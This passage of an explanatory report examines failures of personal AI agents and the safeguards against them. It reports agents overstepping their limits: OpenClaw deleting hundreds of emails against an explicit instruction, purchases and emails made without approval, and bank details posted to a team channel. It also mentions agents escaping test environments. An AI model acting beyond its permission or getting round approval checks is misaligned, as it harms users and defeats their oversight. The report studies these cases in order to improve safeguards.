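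Benning's other complaint was about a gap in the approval system. She had returned a swimsuit and asked the agent to show her alternatives from the same shop. It sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but the shop then confirmed the purchase. By her account, Instinct asked for approval whenever it charged a credit card, but this purchase used store credit. The agent could have made this error even if it understood her taste in swimwear perfectly. Vogel also mentions an investor, Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose Instinct agent sent an email without consulting her. She called the email innocuous, so the complaint was about permission.

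Other agents mixed up people or chat groups, which didn't involve a wrong inference about the user. Shane Mac, who runs a startup in Nashville, had two agents from SpaceXAI's Grok Bot service. One had read-only access to his bank accounts and the other was linked to his company's Slack. His account balances and household bills ended up in a team channel because, he said, the agent had confused chat groups with similar names. Read-only access protected his money but didn't prevent the disclosure. Muse, while organising a birthday party, listed two invited children with the same first name as one guest. The mother, Shalini Dinesh, found the mistake when she checked the list. She also noticed that Muse looked for a clear yes or no and didn't recognise replies like "Oh great, see you there".

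The case that drew the most attention occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, had the personal agent OpenClaw go through her inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she said so. It deleted hundreds of emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software replaces earlier parts with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue's inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she reported that her instruction was lost as a result.

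Yue had told OpenClaw outright what she wanted, and the software dropped the instruction, so the failure didn't require a wrong model of her preferences. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, and Yue concluded that she could trust it with her real one. She called this overconfidence and a "rookie mistake". The fault appears only in large inboxes, so her test could not have revealed it.

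None of these users describes an agent that inferred a lasting habit from a few observations and acted on it, as the calendar assistant did. This is only weak evidence that such errors are rare, because users may not notice them. A user would notice an unexpected swimsuit, but if an agent wrongly infers that its user doesn't care about messages from a certain colleague, it may stop mentioning them, and the user wouldn't know there was anything to complain about.

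### Why these cases give no error rate

Researchers can't calculate an error rate from newspaper stories, which don't report how many tasks the agents attempted. If one in every thousand downloads of Muse had led to a serious mistake in the first two weeks, there would have been about 2,800 mistakes. A handful of newspaper stories would be unsurprising at that rate or at a tenth of it. Reporters also look for striking cases, and they need users who noticed the error and are willing to talk about it.

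Benning told the Wall Street Journal that her agent works perfectly 90 per cent of the time, though this is her impression rather than a count. If it were accurate, someone who gave the agent five tasks a day would run into a problem about every other day.

Incident registers don't reliably show how often agents fail. Vogel cites one that the security firm Manifold launched in October 2026. It lists 59 incidents since July 2025, 42 of them disclosed in the latest four months. The increase could mean that agents had become less reliable, or that more people were using them or reporting failures. Half of the incidents took 70 days or longer to come to light, so the count for recent months was probably incomplete. Counts also depend on what qualifies as an incident. In CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, an Axios reporter estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI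 may be investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, a category that includes agents escaping from test environments.

The companies are better placed to produce figures. Muse records everything it does and every permission its user approves, which is most of the data needed to calculate how often users refuse a proposal or reverse an action. Meta's two announcements describe this record but don't give those rates. OpenAI evidently tests whether its models keep to their instructions, because it held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which CBS News quotes an OpenAI safety executive as saying "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization".

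Published approval rates would still be hard to interpret. If users approved 98 per cent of an agent's proposals, the proposals might be excellent, or the users might be tapping "yes" without looking. Likewise, a low rate of reversals could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that users put up with them. It would help to know how long users look at a prompt and how often they undo a proposal they approved.

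### How much initiative people want

Agents that act unprompted can be very useful. For TechRadar's *I gave Muse access to my personal data*, a reviewer let Muse look through his inbox for anything pressing. Muse found an important message he had missed and drafted a reply, which he edited with Muse before it went out. He had expected little but came away thinking such agents would probably change the world.

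*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) examines when people welcome this kind of help. It distinguishes three degrees of intervention: an agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to review, or act without further confirmation. Thirty students and professionals who were familiar with language models and agents judged 14 written scenarios, including four logs that each covered a week. They chose between pairs of agents and gave ratings on five-point scales.

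| What participants preferred or accepted | Per cent |
|---|---|
| Correct work over flawed work | 92.2 |
| An agent that intervened to the degree the user wanted, when the work was equally good | 88.3 |
| Correct help that competed with what the user was doing | 26.7 |
| Help prepared while the user was inactive, even though it needed correcting | 97.8 |
| Waiting for such help, when immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and cause no conflict | 64.4 |

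The first two percentages don't show whether the quality of the work or the degree of intervention matters more, because that would depend on how flawed the work was and how far the agent overstepped. The next two show that participants strongly preferred imperfect work that was ready in the morning to correct work that got in their way. This is a reason for the calendar assistant to save its question about the Monday series for a quiet moment, since waiting a few hours does no harm.

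The logs were used to test how trust changes. In one, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On the second day, the agent proposes a session and waits for approval. On the fourth, it adds a similar session without asking, then tells the user that it did so. The session is sensible and causes no scheduling conflicts.

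On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent went from respecting the user's limits to overstepping them, and rose by only 1.27 when an agent changed in the other direction. In logs where the agent behaved well, overstepped once and then behaved well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants rated the appropriateness of the final action at 4.71, so they could see that the agent was behaving properly again but still trusted it less than at the start. One participant saw no major harm in what an agent had done but trusted it less because it "handled things differently from what was requested".

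These results affect the earlier calculation about when to ask, which gave a correct cancellation its full value of 5 units whether or not the assistant had asked first. Suppose that acting without permission also reduces the user's trust, a loss of $t$ units even when the cancellation is right. Cancelling without asking is then worth at most $5 - t$, while asking is worth 4 when the assistant is certain to be right. If $t$ is greater than 1, asking is better however confident the assistant is.

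The study is limited because its participants read about somebody else's agent and lost nothing when it overstepped. They were also more familiar with the technology than most buyers of Muse. In the language-class log, the agent disobeyed an explicit instruction, so the drop in trust may have been a reaction more to disobedience than to an honest misjudgement of how much help someone wants. A user who had never asked for confirmation might have been pleased to find the session booked.

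Oh and colleagues also tested 23 combinations of nine language models and different agent software in ten simulated scenarios, each lasting seven to ten days and run with three kinds of user. Claude Opus 5 scored highest for anticipating needs and doing the work well, averaging 65.1 out of 100, but it intervened to the degree the user preferred only 52.4 per cent of the time. The other models did so 39 to 51 per cent of the time. Letting GPT-5.6 Sol reason more improved its work from 50.0 to 58.9 points but did not steadily bring its interventions closer to what users wanted.

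The researchers also had language models estimate how much users would trust these agents. Those estimates tracked the quality of the work much more closely than how much the agents intervened. Opus 5 received 4.60 out of 5 for technical competence and 4.72 for how understandable it was, despite overstepping or holding back too much in nearly half of the cases. Developers who rely on a language model as the judge could therefore miss the behaviour that lowered trust in the human study.

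In a study in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, 34 participants worked through scenarios like those on a phone. They more often preferred the responses of an assistant that adapted to them over those of versions that didn't, and they reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted over several sessions. Among other things, the assistant learned how much control a user wanted to keep, such as wanting to approve any purchase above $50. Satisfaction is a useful measure, but a user can be satisfied with an assistant that holds a false belief about them if it hasn't acted on that belief yet.

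### How well the safeguards work

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, and too many prompts can discourage careful reading. In an invented example, an agent takes five serious actions and 45 trivial ones a day. If it asks only about the serious ones, its user might read 90 per cent of the prompts carefully. If it asks about all 50, the user might read 30 per cent carefully. Assuming the user catches every mistake in the prompts read carefully and none in the rest, asking about everything lets through 70 per cent of serious mistakes, compared with 10 per cent when the agent asks only about serious actions.

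A prompt should also give the evidence behind the proposal. If it read "The last four reports don't list you. Cancel the Monday series for all nine people?", a user who joins by phone would spot the error immediately.

Prompts also have to cover every route to the same result. Instinct's approval link seems to have depended on how the agent paid, when it should have covered every purchase. Muse has a second agent, the Sentinel, which runs separately and checks what the main agent does and sends out against the user's permissions. Meta says nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless the Sentinel approves it. This kind of check might have caught the swimsuit purchase, but it might not have prevented the cancellation of the Monday meeting. If the user had allowed Muse to change the calendar freely, the cancellation would have been within its permissions, and the Sentinel would not have examined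 the mistaken belief behind it.

A written rule works only if the software applies it reliably. Yue's instruction was part of a conversation, and the agent lost it along with the rest of the text. Afterwards, OpenClaw told her that it had saved the instruction in its memory as a hard rule. That may keep the instruction from being lost again, but in the tests of remembered preferences, models often ignored limits they could read. A rule that blocks the delete command until the user confirms works even if the model ignores the instruction. OpenAI takes this approach by giving dots read-only tools for background research. A dot may come to a wrong conclusion overnight, but it can't act on it with those tools.

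Meta lets users see and edit what Muse remembers, tell it to forget a topic or a person, or delete everything. If the calendar assistant's user found "never attends the Monday meeting" in a similar list of memories, they could fix the error in seconds. But most people have no reason to read their assistant's notes until something has gone wrong. Deleting the entry might not be enough, because an assistant that can still see the four blank reports could infer the same thing again next week, so it is better to replace the entry with "joins by phone".

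Activity logs help users find past mistakes. Copilot's history groups its actions into accepted, followed, declined and deleted, with an explanation for each. When an action comes from a written instruction, the user can compare the two directly, but an inferred habit is harder to check unless the explanation also mentions the evidence for it. Muse's record includes what it plans to do next, which gives the user a chance to step in beforehand. However, a user who can see what an agent is doing may still be unable to stop it. Yue saw her emails disappearing and couldn't interrupt the agent from her phone.

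Undoing a mistake is easiest when it affects only the user. Meta says that eligible purchases Muse makes through the payment service Link come with free returns, so a shopper with an unwanted swimsuit would lose only the time it takes to send it back. Vogel points out that an intimate disclosure can't be taken back. Neither could the disclosure of Mac's bank balances once his colleagues had seen them. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta recommends that a human confirm irreversible actions before its newer Muse models take them. To follow that advice, an agent has to recognise which actions are irreversible, and it could easily misjudge whether cancelling a meeting is one of them.
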